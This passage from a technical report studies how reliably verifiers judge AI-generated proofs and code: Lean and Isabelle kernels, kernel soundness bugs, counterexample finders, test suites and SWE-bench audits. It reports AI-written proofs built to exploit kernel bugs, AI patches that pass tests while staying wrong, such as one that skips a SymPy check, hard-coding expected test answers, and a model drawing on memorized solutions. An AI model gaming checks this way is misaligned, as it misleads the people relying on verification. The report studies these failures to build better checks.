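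After `left`, the term is `Or.inl ?g`, where the hole `?g` needs a proof of P. Nothing in the state can fill it, so the kernel never receives a finished term. Every verdict on an unfinished proof therefore comes from the tactic code, which Lean doesn't trust. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that this is deliberate, and that the kernel must reject badly formed terms on its own, whatever produced them. A faulty tactic can waste a prover's time during the search, but the kernel should catch the mistake at the end.

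Rocq (formerly Coq) works in much the same way, but Isabelle does not need to store a proof term. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) traces Isabelle's approach to Robin Milner, who designed a programming language in which only the kernel's rules of inference can create a theorem. The kernel therefore handles each inference as the tactic runs. An unfinished Isabelle proof is a theorem stating that the remaining goals imply the original one. After `left`, that theorem is "P implies P ∨ Q", which is valid, so Isabelle's kernel doesn't detect the dead end either.

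### Sound steps that Lean rejects

Lean has γ = 0 in principle, because every sound step is legal and a legal tactic runs without an error, but in practice a check can fail for reasons that have little to do with the step.

One reason is a limit on time or memory. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof-search system that allows 90 seconds for each call to Lean and 600 seconds for each theorem. If a theorem runs out of time, the system retries it once with the same settings. With the model GPT-6 Luna, it solved three of the 12 theorems it retried, so running out of time was weak evidence that the system couldn't find a proof. The system also checks several candidates in one call, where one slow candidate can use up the time for all the others. When that happens, it splits the batch and checks again.

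A one-sided critic can't count a timeout as a rejection unless the definition of a legal step includes the limit. Lean can measure its work by memory allocations instead of seconds, so the limit is largely independent of the machine's speed.

Lean can also accept a step under one version of its library, Mathlib, and reject it under another. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released on 30 April 2025, used the lemma name `sqrt_eq_iff_sq_eq`. Mathlib's maintainers had deprecated that name eight weeks earlier in favour of `sqrt_eq_iff_eq_sq`. Once they delete a deprecated name, Lean rejects every step that uses it.

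Acharya and colleagues froze Lean at version 4.29.0 so that it would not change during their experiments. By November 2026, the newest release candidate was eight versions later (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.37.0-rc1 (2026-11-18)*, 2026). Even so, 32 of their 244 test theorems used notation already retired in the frozen version. Lean could not parse these statements until the researchers updated them, so it would have rejected every proof of them, correct or not.

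The third cause is a correct idea written as a step too large for Lean to check. In one theorem from their test set, the goal is to show that a number n is at least 64 if it is greater than 10 and is both a square and a cube. Claude Haiku 5.5 assumed that n < 64, wrote n = t³, and claimed that t < 4, which follows because 4³ = 64. But the model left the proof of this claim to `nlinarith`, a tactic for arithmetic inequalities, which couldn't find one. All five of the model's attempts failed at this point. A few extra lines using the fact that t³ increases with t were enough to prove the claim.

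Whether this counts as a false rejection depends on whether the step is the command or the claim it tries to prove. The command "prove t < 4 with `nlinarith`" is illegal, so Lean correctly rejected it. But the claim "t < 4" is sound, and a system that discarded it along with the command would lose a good step. This is common. Claude Haiku 5.5 failed to prove 69 theorems in five attempts, and on 46 of them at least one attempt stopped at an arithmetic step that Lean's automation couldn't complete. GPT-6 Luna failed on 95 theorems, and the same thing happened on 45 of them.

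### Unsound steps that Lean accepts

Legal dead ends, such as the one after `left`, are the main problem for a step critic. Legal steps also often fail to complete a proof. For 41 of the 69 theorems Claude Haiku 5.5 failed to prove, and 56 of the 95 GPT-6 Luna failed to prove (about 59% each), Lean accepted every step of at least one attempt but goals remained. Some of those attempts had reached a dead end and others only needed more steps, but Lean's verdicts don't distinguish the two.

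A second problem arises before the first proof step, when the formal statement differs from the intended one. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can check that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one someone meant. Breen and colleagues cite a reported accuracy of 93.5% for the statements in Lean Workbook, a collection of about 57,000 problems that language models translated into Lean. At that rate, about 3,700 would be wrong. Later analyses also found errors of meaning in the collection.

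An incorrect formalization of a theorem can be too easy to prove, in which case Lean accepts a proof that doesn't establish the intended theorem. It can also be false, in which case the starting state has no proof and the theory of one-sided critics doesn't apply, because it assumes a valid starting state.

Unfinished proofs can also pass a careless check. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof while people work on the rest of a file. A file that contains it compiles with a warning but no error. Breen and colleagues' system therefore accepts a proof only if it compiles and contains no placeholder. The agent writing the proof sometimes stops while errors remain, so a second language-model agent applies this rule. It compiles the file with Lean but doesn't edit it. In a step-by-step prover, `sorry` or a new axiom could close any goal in one move, so the prover has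 to exclude both from the available steps.

### Kernel bugs and independent rechecking

Kernel bugs are the rarest cause of a wrong acceptance, but potentially the most serious, because the kernel's check is final. Several were discovered in 2026, partly because AI systems had become good at finding them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

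Three days after that release, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences in which even numbers are halved and odd numbers are tripled and increased by one. He produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited a different bug. Both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language, accepted it. De Moura reports that the kernels had unrelated bugs and that the proof was built to pass both. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a reduced version of the problem.

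The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) notes that the bug also affected checks with Comparator. Lean's documentation recommends this tool for proofs that might be malicious, which include any AI-written proof nobody has reviewed. Comparator validates a finished proof rather than choosing between two candidate steps, so it is not a comparator in the sense used here.

Ordinary proof search is unlikely to trigger the bugs found in July, because they were reachable only through metaprogramming, which constructs Lean objects directly instead of using normal tactics. The risk is higher for a model that can write arbitrary Lean code and is rewarded whenever Lean accepts it.

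People disagree about how much independent rechecking helps. Two days after the Collatz bug was fixed, Machine Logic objected that there was no known case of an independent checker catching an unsound proof that had passed a proof assistant's own kernel. De Moura's account, published two days later, partly answers this. An OpenAI researcher had used a security-focused AI to find more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. But these mistakes were found by deliberately searching for them, so they don't show how often rechecking would catch a false proof in everyday use.

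Checkers that share code or design can also share mistakes, as language-model judges do. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) describes a Lean checker written in Lean and partly proved correct. The project exposed one soundness bug. But the checker's treatment of the definitions involved in the Collatz bug was copied from the official kernel, so it had that bug too.

By October, Lean had a stronger defence. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced a built-in command that rechecks a whole project, optionally with four additional kernels. Claude models wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under a Lean developer's supervision. Everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of a contradiction unless set theory is inconsistent.

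This proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's own code, but not in the compiler and runtime it depends on. A translation into Rust, also verified against the original algorithm, reduces that risk, because two separate compilers are unlikely to have the same bug. The extra checking takes little time for a project of ordinary size, since con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds on eight threads.

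Even a perfect kernel protects only users who look at its result. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) reports a now-fixed bug outside the kernel that made a bogus proof appear checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) concluded that Lean code is real evidence for a theorem, but that AI-written code needs further tests first. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers the month before, about 45% of them with Lean code, and nobody had yet run those tests systematically.

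### Keeping the good part of a failed proof

VERITAS uses Lean's checks of individual steps to rescue proofs that fail as a whole. Acharya and colleagues tested it on miniF2F, a set of competition problems stated in Lean. With one attempt per theorem, Claude Haiku 5.5 failed on 44% of the 244 test theorems and GPT-6 Luna on 52%.

These are failure rates for whole proofs, and the rate for single tactics can be much lower. If each tactic failed independently 5% of the time, 86% of three-line proofs would pass, but only 42% of seventeen-line proofs. Discarding a long proof because of one bad line therefore wastes many good steps.

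The system first asks the model for five complete proofs. If none passes, it starts a search:

1. It finds the line where Lean reported the first error, keeps the steps before that line, and confirms them with Lean. The goal at that point becomes a new state.
2. It selects a state to work on, which can also be the original theorem.
3. The language model writes six ways to finish the proof from there. Its prompt includes the current goal, earlier failed attempts, Lean's error messages and possibly useful lemmas.
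4. Lean checks all six in one call. If a proof fails, an ordinary program replaces the faulty step with a fixed combination of standard tactics and tries again.
5. The accepted beginnings of failed proofs become further states, and the cycle repeats up to ten times.

In the square-and-cube example, all five attempts had failed at t < 4, but Lean had accepted the five steps before it. VERITAS started from the state after those steps, and the model finished the proof in the first round.

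To select a state, the search balances a state's estimated promise against how little the search has explored it. A state s′ reached from s gets the score

V(s′) + 0.7 · √( ln(n + 1) / (1 + n′) ),

where V(s′) is the estimated chance of finishing from s′, and n and n′ count the visits to s and s′. Staying at s gets a similar score. The search can always return to an earlier state, so a legal dead end isn't fatal.

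The estimates V come from a language model that Acharya and colleagues call the Critic. Unlike a one-sided critic, it can be wrong in both directions. It also determines which theorems get the full ten rounds and which get only two. Over both runs, the search proved three of the 52 theorems to which the Critic gave a chance below 10%, and 60 of the 84 it rated higher. Without the Critic, the search cost 41% more with Claude Haiku 5.5 and proved one extra theorem, and it cost 26% more with GPT-6 Luna and proved five extra. The Critic is useful for allocating effort, but discarding every theorem it rates poorly would lose some that are provable.

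The table shows how many of the 244 theorems each method solved. The step-by-step agent proposes one tactic at a time and backtracks when it gets stuck.

| Method | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Five whole proofs | 175 | 149 |
| Step-by-step agent | 209 | 193 |
| VERITAS, one round of search | 204 | 189 |
| VERITAS without Lean's error messages | 208 | 197 |
| VERITAS without the tree of partial proofs | 210 | 204 |
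| VERITAS | 212 | 202 |

The full system solved 86.9% of the theorems with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 82.8% with GPT-6 Luna. It clearly beat the step-by-step agent with GPT-6 Luna (p = 0.004), but its lead with Claude Haiku 5.5 could easily have been chance (p = 0.3). The search itself was much cheaper with both models, costing $0.77 rather than $2.32 with one model and $1.36 rather than $3.47 with the other.

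Saving partial proofs had little effect on the number of theorems proved. Of the 37 additional proofs found with Claude Haiku 5.5, 16 continued from a saved state, as did 23 of the 53 found with GPT-6 Luna. But without the tree of saved states, one model proved two fewer theorems and the other proved two more. The models could usually write the same opening steps again, so the tree mainly reduced the cost, by about 10%. Repeating the search for several rounds helped more, adding 8 theorems with one model and 13 with the other compared with a single round.

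The system repaired or completed some of the original failed attempts with standard tactics before querying the language model again. This produced 10 of the additional proofs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 17 of those with GPT-6 Luna.

### Searching for counterexamples

Lean accepts a step that leads to a false goal, but a single counterexample can show that the goal is false. QuickCheck, originally a tool for testing Haskell programs, tests a claimed property on random inputs. Isabelle has a similar tool for testing conjectures, and Lean has Plausible. Nitpick, another Isabelle tool, uses a logic solver to search for a small finite counterexample, where the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails.

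Any of these counterexample finders can serve as a critic. After each candidate step, we run the tool on the remaining goals and reject the step if it finds a counterexample. A provable goal has no counterexample, so the critic never rejects a sound step. The simplest example is the critic described earlier, which tries random truth values.

The counterexample has to be genuine, though. Nitpick sometimes has to approximate infinite sets, and a critic should ignore the results it marks as possibly spurious. One failed value also doesn't refute a goal that leaves the choice of value open. To prove that some number has the square 49, for example, a tactic may leave the number undecided and ask for a proof that its square is 49. Even though 3 fails, a later step can still choose 7.

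How often such a critic catches a false goal depends on the goal and on how the tool picks its examples. Suppose a step reduces a proof to the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n. The claim holds for n = 0 to 39 and fails at 40, where the value is 41². A tool that tries only 0 to 39 will accept the step every time. If a tool instead picks n at random from 0 to 99, 14 of the 100 values are counterexamples, so one test misses with probability 86% and twenty independent tests all miss with probability just under 5%.

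Some dead ends are much easier to detect. In the earlier example from OptProver, a tempting tactic leaves a goal that requires u log(u/v) − u to be at least zero in the case of a single term. If we draw u and v uniformly between 0 and 1, this is negative about 82% of the time. A single random test would usually reveal a dead end that otherwise shows up only as a failed search. (Since computers approximate logarithms, the critic should reject only if the value is negative by more than the possible rounding error.)

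Restrictive hypotheses make random testing much weaker. In the square-and-cube problem, a test is informative only if its values satisfy n = x² = t³ and n > 10. If the tool picks n, x and t independently from 0 to 99, only one of the million possible triples satisfies these conditions (n = 64, x = 8, t = 4). If a bad step changed the goal from n ≥ 64 to n ≥ 65, random testing would almost never find the counterexample. A solver is much more likely to find it because it can search directly for values that satisfy the hypotheses.

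Counterexample finders therefore come closer than Lean itself to a one-sided verifier of soundness, but in general they satisfy only half of the definition. They have γ = 0, so a prover can safely reject any step they refute. But no single ν below 1 covers every goal, because there is always a false goal whose smallest counterexample lies outside the range they search. They also accept legal steps that make no progress.

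A language model's judgment that a goal is false is a weaker reason to reject it than a counterexample, which can be checked. The Critic in VERITAS flagged 9 theorems as false in one run and 12 in the other, but the search proved one of them. A critic that required a valid counterexample would not have made that mistake.

### Translating informal steps into Lean

Many models write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which Lean can't check directly. One approach is to translate each step into a Lean statement, run an automatic prover on it, and accept the step if the prover succeeds. Ax-Prover works similarly. It writes an informal sketch, turns each step into a Lean statement with a placeholder for its proof, and then tries to replace the placeholders with proofs one by one.

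This kind of checker is a certifier, not a one-sided critic. If the translation is faithful and the prover finds a proof, the claim is correct. If the prover fails, that doesn't show that the claim is false, because the prover may have run out of time or lacked a lemma.

Such failures can be very common on hard problems. For comparison with VERITAS, Acharya and colleagues built a method in which a language model drafts intermediate claims without feedback from Lean, and automatic tactics try to prove them. They ran it on the theorems that five whole-proof attempts had failed to prove. VERITAS proved 37 of these with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 53 with GPT-6 Luna, so those theorems are provable. The comparison method proved only one of the 37 and two of the 53.

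These figures are for whole theorems chosen for their difficulty, and some failures may have come from bad sketches instead of weak automation. The method was also a reimplementation of DSP+, and the original scored 80.7% on all of miniF2F under its own conditions. But the results show how many provable theorems a system could wrongly reject by treating a failed automatic proof as a refutation.

An unfaithful translation can also cause a false acceptance. If each step had a 93.5% chance of being translated correctly, matching the accuracy of statements in Lean Workbook, and errors were independent, a ten-step proof would contain at least one mistranslated step about 49% of the time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI can change the meaning of a proof until Lean accepts it. They argue that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about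 the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one.

If the formal statement is faithful, any valid Lean proof establishes the theorem, whether or not it follows the written argument. A mismatch between the two matters for a step verifier, which has to decide whether the written steps are correct. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. Like the hardness result for circuits, this is a worst-case result, and it doesn't establish how often translation fails on typical proofs.

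Translating research mathematics into Lean is often impractical. According to Barkallah and colleagues, Lean's libraries lack much of the necessary background, and formalizing a research result can take experts months or years. Their system instead rewrites a proof as small blocks of ordinary language, each with explicit assumptions and a conclusion, and a language model checks the blocks one at a time. In one example, the system caught an error in a proof that had shown a set could not contain both d and −d, then used this as if it meant that all the set's nonzero members had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. Because a language model does both the rewriting and the checking, the system can still wrongly accept or reject a proof.

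### Choosing among finished proofs

The gap between legal and sound steps disappears when the candidates are complete proofs, because Lean can check whether each one proves the theorem. Apart from errors caused by time limits, wrong statements or kernel bugs, Lean doesn't accept incorrect proofs or reject correct ones.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured how well a language model could make the same choice without Lean's verdicts. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B wrote five proofs for each of the 164 problems in miniF2F-hard, a difficult subset of miniF2F, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B selected one proof per problem.

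| Method | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One proof per problem | about 32 | 19.5% |
| Language model selects from five | 41 | 25.0% |
| Perfect selection from five | 53 | 32.3% |

The language model achieved 43% of the possible gain. The improvement over a single proof may be due to chance (p = 0.064), and Sunkaraneni and colleagues call the result suggestive. Selecting among the five proofs took about 98,000 output tokens per problem, more than twice the 42,000 used to write them.

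Running Lean on the five proofs achieves the perfect-selection score of 32.3% without using any language-model tokens. The experiment therefore tests language-model judgment and is not a sensible way to pick a Lean proof. Its result is more relevant to informal proofs, which have no such checker. For the other 111 problems, none of the five proofs was correct, so even a perfect selector could only have rejected them all.

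## Tests, type checkers and plan checkers as the verifier

Most software has no formal specification for a proof assistant to check it against. Developers instead run a program on some inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. If the expected outputs are right, this check is one-sided, because a correct program passes every test but a faulty one also passes if no test reaches the fault. When the candidates are complete programs or patches, a single step finishes the task, so a sound step is a correct program. Single edits to an unfinished program are much harder to test.

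### Random tests and fixed suites

Suppose a faulty program gives the wrong answer on a fraction q of its possible inputs, and we test it on n inputs chosen independently at random. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − q, so all of them miss it with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If the program fails on 1% of inputs (q = 0.01), 100 tests miss the fault about 37% of the time, and 500 tests miss it about 0.7% of the time. If it fails on one input in a million, 500 tests will almost always miss the fault, and it takes about 4.6 million tests to bring the chance of a miss below 1%.

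A single random test has a false-acceptance rate of 1 − q, where q is the probability that the test exposes the fault. This probability varies between faulty programs and is usually unknown. For a function of one 64-bit number, the tightest bound that holds for every faulty program is 1 − 2⁻⁶⁴, which is too close to 1 to be useful.

We can prove a much better bound for some kinds of program, such as those that compute polynomials. Suppose a function should compute (a + b)², but a model writes a² + b². The two formulas differ by 2ab, which is zero only if a or b is zero. If we pick both numbers at random from 0 to 999, one test misses the error about 0.2% of the time. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma generalizes this example. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on a random input with probability at most d/N, if we choose each variable independently and uniformly from the same N numbers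 and the arithmetic is exact.

The value of q also depends on how we choose the inputs. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a task from Django, a Python web framework, in which the code has to pass a database password to another program. Python accepts only text there, so the developers' patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five AI-written patches left out the conversion and still passed, because the existing test used a text password. A million random text passwords would not have exposed the mistake either, because q is zero for text passwords.

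A fixed test suite, by contrast, gives the same verdict on every run. Reusing 500 stored random inputs is reasonable for programs written without knowledge of them, but not for programs from a model that can read the stored tests or trains against them. Some faulty programs are also likely to pass when many are tested. Among 1,000 faulty programs that each fail on 1% of inputs, about seven would pass all 500 tests.

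Random inputs also don't come with expected outputs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible sources for them, including existing tests, a reference program and a human reviewer, and each can be wrong. Some failures can be detected without an expected output. Opad, one of the tools reviewed in the paper, looks only for crashes and memory errors, and it rejected 321 of 427 patches that researchers had labeled as wrong. But even a crash can be misleading. In one case, a valid patch triggered an unrelated bug that was already in the program.

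### Checking one output at a time

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a way to check a program's answers without knowing the right ones in advance. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, define a checker for a function f as a randomized procedure that receives a program P, an input x and a number k. It can also run P on other inputs. It has to satisfy two conditions:

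- If P is correct on every input, the checker answers CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.
- If P gives the wrong output on x, the checker answers BUGGY with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

A well-known example of program checking concerns a program that decides whether two networks, G and H, are identical apart from the names of their points. If the program answers no, the checker tosses a coin to choose G or H, renames the chosen network's points at random, and runs the program on G and the renamed network. If G and H differ, a correct program answers yes exactly when the coin chose G. If they are identical, the renamed network gives no information about the coin toss, so the program's answer matches the coin only half the time. A wrong "no" therefore passes ten rounds with probability at most 1 in 1,024.

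The definition lets a checker reject a correct program with a small probability, whereas a one-sided verifier never does. Mori and Itoh's *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers* likewise requires both verdicts to be right only "with high probability". Some checkers do better than the definition requires, such as the one in the network example, which never rejects a correct program.

The second difference matters more when choosing among answers. If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, the definition allows the checker to return either verdict. A BUGGY verdict is therefore evidence of a fault somewhere in the program, but the answer on x may still be correct, and a system that discards every answer marked BUGGY could reject a correct one. Freivalds' check avoids this problem by examining only the claimed product, without running the program that produced it.

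### Type checkers and static analysis

A type checker looks for mismatches, such as adding a number to text, without running the program. Lean's kernel is a type checker too, but its types can express whole theorems. In most programming languages, the type of an addition function specifies little more than that it takes two numbers and returns a number. A function that subtracts by mistake has the same type, so the checker accepts it.

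Type checkers also reject some programs that would run correctly. Suppose a program takes a whole number n, sets x to 5 if n² ≥ 0 and to the word "five" otherwise, then computes x + 1. Since n² is never negative, x is always 5 and the addition works. A typical type checker still rejects the program because one branch sets x to text.

A more precise checker could handle this example, but no checker can handle every such case, because whether a given branch ever runs is undecidable in general. A checker that always finishes and never accepts a program with a type error must therefore reject some harmless programs. Columbia University's *Lecture 0* maintains that such systems can still verify virtually every program people care about. If a project requires all its code to pass the type checker, a program that fails is unacceptable even if it would run safely, so rejecting it isn't a false rejection.

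In static analysis, which examines code without running it, "sound" has yet another meaning. The lecture slides *Program Analysis* call an analysis sound if it finds every bug of a certain kind, and complete if it reports only real bugs. A sound analysis can therefore act as a certifier that code has no bugs of that kind, while a one-sided critic has to be complete. According to the slides, most analyses lack at least one of the two properties.

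Developers of static analysis usually accept false alarms to keep soundness. Microsoft's *Randomized Algorithms for Formal Verification* instead proposes an analysis that raises no false alarms but has a small, controllable probability of missing an error. In this report's terms, that is a one-sided verifier with a known ν.

### Two tasks with a ready-made check

Sunkaraneni and colleagues compared mechanical checks with a committee of language-model judges on two tasks. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks into a target arrangement by moving one block at a time. In LiveCodeBench, it writes a program that must pass hidden tests, and each problem also comes with a few public tests. The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, made five proposals for each problem.

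| Method | Blocksworld (598 problems) | LiveCodeBench (258 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal | 59.5% | 70.2% |
| Plan checker or public tests | 99.0% | 75.2% |
| Language-model committee | 99.0% | 75.2% |
| Perfect selection | – | 81.0% |

On Blocksworld, the committee matched the plan checker but used 113.7 million tokens to generate and judge proposals, compared with 18.1 million to generate five plans per problem and run the checker on them. Stopping at the first valid plan would have reduced the 18.1 million to 6.1 million. The researchers conclude that wherever a reliable checker that needs little computation exists, it is preferable to learned judgment.

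The public tests on LiveCodeBench are a weaker check. As long as they agree with the hidden tests, they never reject a correct program, but some wrong programs pass them. The filter and the committee each achieved 46% of the possible gain, although the committee read and wrote about 400,000 tokens per problem to judge the proposals. On about 15 problems, the pool contained a correct program but the filter didn't select one. The committee missed about as many, though not necessarily on the same problems.

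The plan checker judges finished plans, but in Blocksworld we can also judge single moves. A block is settled if it and every block beneath it are in their final positions. The rank of an arrangement is the number of unsettled blocks that are not on the table, plus the number of unsettled blocks that belong on top of another block. This is the number of moves needed to put the first group on the table and then build the target stacks.

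For example, suppose C is on A, B is on the table, and the target is a stack with A on B and B on C. The rank is 3. Moving C to the table lowers it to 2, so that move is sound. Moving B onto C raises the rank to 4 because C is still in the wrong place, even though B belongs on C. A short program can compute the rank before and after any legal move, so with this definition of progress, a step verifier can have γ = 0 and ν = 0. The hardness result for circuits doesn't apply to a task with this much structure.

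### Wrong patches that pass

Real software projects rarely have checks this good. The most thorough measurements are of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 repair tasks described earlier. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, a patch must pass two groups of tests. The first group fails on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the second should pass both before and after the fix.

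*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 passing patches from three coding systems. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. When the researchers ran the projects' other tests as well, 7.8% of the patches failed.

They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' own solution. On these tests, 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from that solution. In one case, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic simplification turned off. The AI-written patch removed the error by skipping the check whenever simplification was off, so the library accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

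A difference doesn't prove that a patch is wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, often because the task description didn't specify what the program should do. Counting only the clear errors, they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were incorrect.

Yu and colleagues found a higher rate among 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading systems. They had a language model write plausible but wrong variants of the developers' solutions, then write tests to catch the variants that had passed. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%. On 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests had at first required details specific to the developers' solution, and the researchers corrected them. Excluding rejections on those 53 tasks leaves 1,683, or 15.2% of the 11,041 patches.

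These percentages are shares of the accepted patches, whereas a false-acceptance rate is a share of the wrong patches. The leading system passed the original tests on 394 tasks and the strengthened tests on 311, so the original tests accepted 83 patches that the strengthened tests rejected. Those 83 are 21% of the patches the original tests accepted. The original tests rejected another 106. If all 189 of these patches were wrong, the original tests accepted 44% of the system's wrong patches. The true rate is higher if some of the 106 were correct, and lower if some of the 83 were.

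Project maintainers consider more than whether a patch passes tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches, even after it adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. Working code can still be unsuitable for a project, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how often the patches misbehave. The AI systems also had no chance to revise their patches in response to comments, as a human developer would.

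Tests written by the AI system are another possible critic, but the same misreading of the task may affect both the tests and the patch. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment with 449 tasks. Of the patches that passed the AI-written tests, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o failed the hidden tests. The models then revised their code using the AI-written tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of patches that passed both sets rose from 179 to 187, but the number that passed only the AI-written tests rose from 50 to 64, so passing those tests became weaker evidence that a patch was correct.

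### Correct patches that fail

The other premise, that the verifier never rejects a correct candidate, also fails on this benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the tasks.

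The most common fault, on 35.5% of the tasks, was a test that only a particular implementation could pass. For example, one task is to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type annotations. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't in the task description, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails before its behavior is tested.

On another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. For example, SymPy's developers fixed three problems with one function in a single patch. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so a model can do exactly what the description requires and still fail.

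The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for o3. But it corresponds to about 82 tasks, which is already 16% of the full 500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

Tests that are too strict can also favor a model that has memorized the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. On one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter in a later version.

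OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject correct solutions, and others have tests that accept incomplete ones. Human reviewers chose insufficient testing as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and an automated review did so in 4.1%.

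Adding tests may catch more wrong patches, but it can't make a suite accept a correct patch that an existing test rejects. Someone has to repair or remove the faulty test. As Wu and colleagues point out, if the patches stay the same and each must pass every test, a larger suite can accept only the same patches or fewer. The software that reads the test results also needs checking. In one study that Wu and colleagues review, corrections to that software alone changed the recorded result for 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

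### One edit in an unfinished program

A sound edit only has to bring the program closer to a correct patch. The program may still be broken afterward, so ordinary tests are a poor critic of single steps.

Suppose the task is to add a required parameter to a function that the program calls in three places. This takes four edits, one to the function and one to each call, and a natural rank is the number of places still to change. Every edit lowers the rank by one, so all four are sound. But if the model changes the function first, the three old calls stop working. If it changes a call first, that call passes a value the function doesn't yet accept. Either way, the type checker reports an error and some tests may fail. A critic that rejected any edit causing a new error would reject all four possible first steps.

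The model could satisfy this critic by first giving the new parameter a default value so that the old calls keep working, then updating the calls one at a time, and finally removing the default. The critic would accept every step on this longer route, but it would still reject the sound steps on the direct one, so γ would still be 1.

Tests can also accept an edit that makes no progress. Adding a comment, for example, leaves every test result unchanged. Hard-coding the expected answer for one test input turns a failing test into a passing one but brings the program no closer to a general solution.

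One remedy is to make the steps larger. If the model makes several edits and submits them together once the program should work again, the existing tests can check the whole group. The tests will still reject a sound group if the task requires behavior that an old test forbids. Sunkaraneni and colleagues use the largest steps in their software experiments, where each candidate is a complete patch. For smaller steps, they treat visible tests, type checks and code-style checks as evidence about an edit, without assuming that every failure proves it wrong.

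## Verifiers that sometimes reject sound steps

When a verifier sometimes rejects sound steps, its rejection is evidence against a step but not proof that the step is wrong. The verifier can still be used to compare two steps, though less reliably. Running it repeatedly as a critic is risky, because each extra run is another chance to discard a sound step.

### The comparator's edge when both errors occur

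Let the verifier accept a sound step a with probability t and an unsound step b with probability f. The comparator follows the same rule as before, taking the accepted step if the verdicts differ and tossing a fair coin if they match. If the two verdicts are independent, it chooses a with probability

t(1 − f) + ½[tf + (1 − t)(1 − f)] = 1/2 + (t − f)/2.

The edge is therefore (t − f)/2. Setting t = 1 and f = ν gives back the one-sided result.

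As with a one-sided verifier, the two verdicts need not be independent. The table shows this for t = 0.9 and f = 0.5.

| How the verdicts vary together | Accepts only a | Accepts only b | Tie | Chance of choosing a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Matching as often as possible | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Differing as often as possible | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

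Dependence does affect a comparator that abstains on ties. It picks the unsound step in 5% of pairs in the top row, 0% in the middle row and 10% in the bottom row. With a one-sided verifier, it would never pick the unsound step.

The comparator's success rate on these pairs equals the verifier's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sound steps it accepts and the share of unsound steps it rejects. Ordinary accuracy can mislead. If 2% of proposals are sound, a verifier that rejects everything is right 98% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, and the comparator built from it does no better than chance. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same measure for a different purpose, choosing language-model judges that correctly estimate how often each model's outputs have some property. Its argument also uses the difference t − f, known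 as Youden's J.

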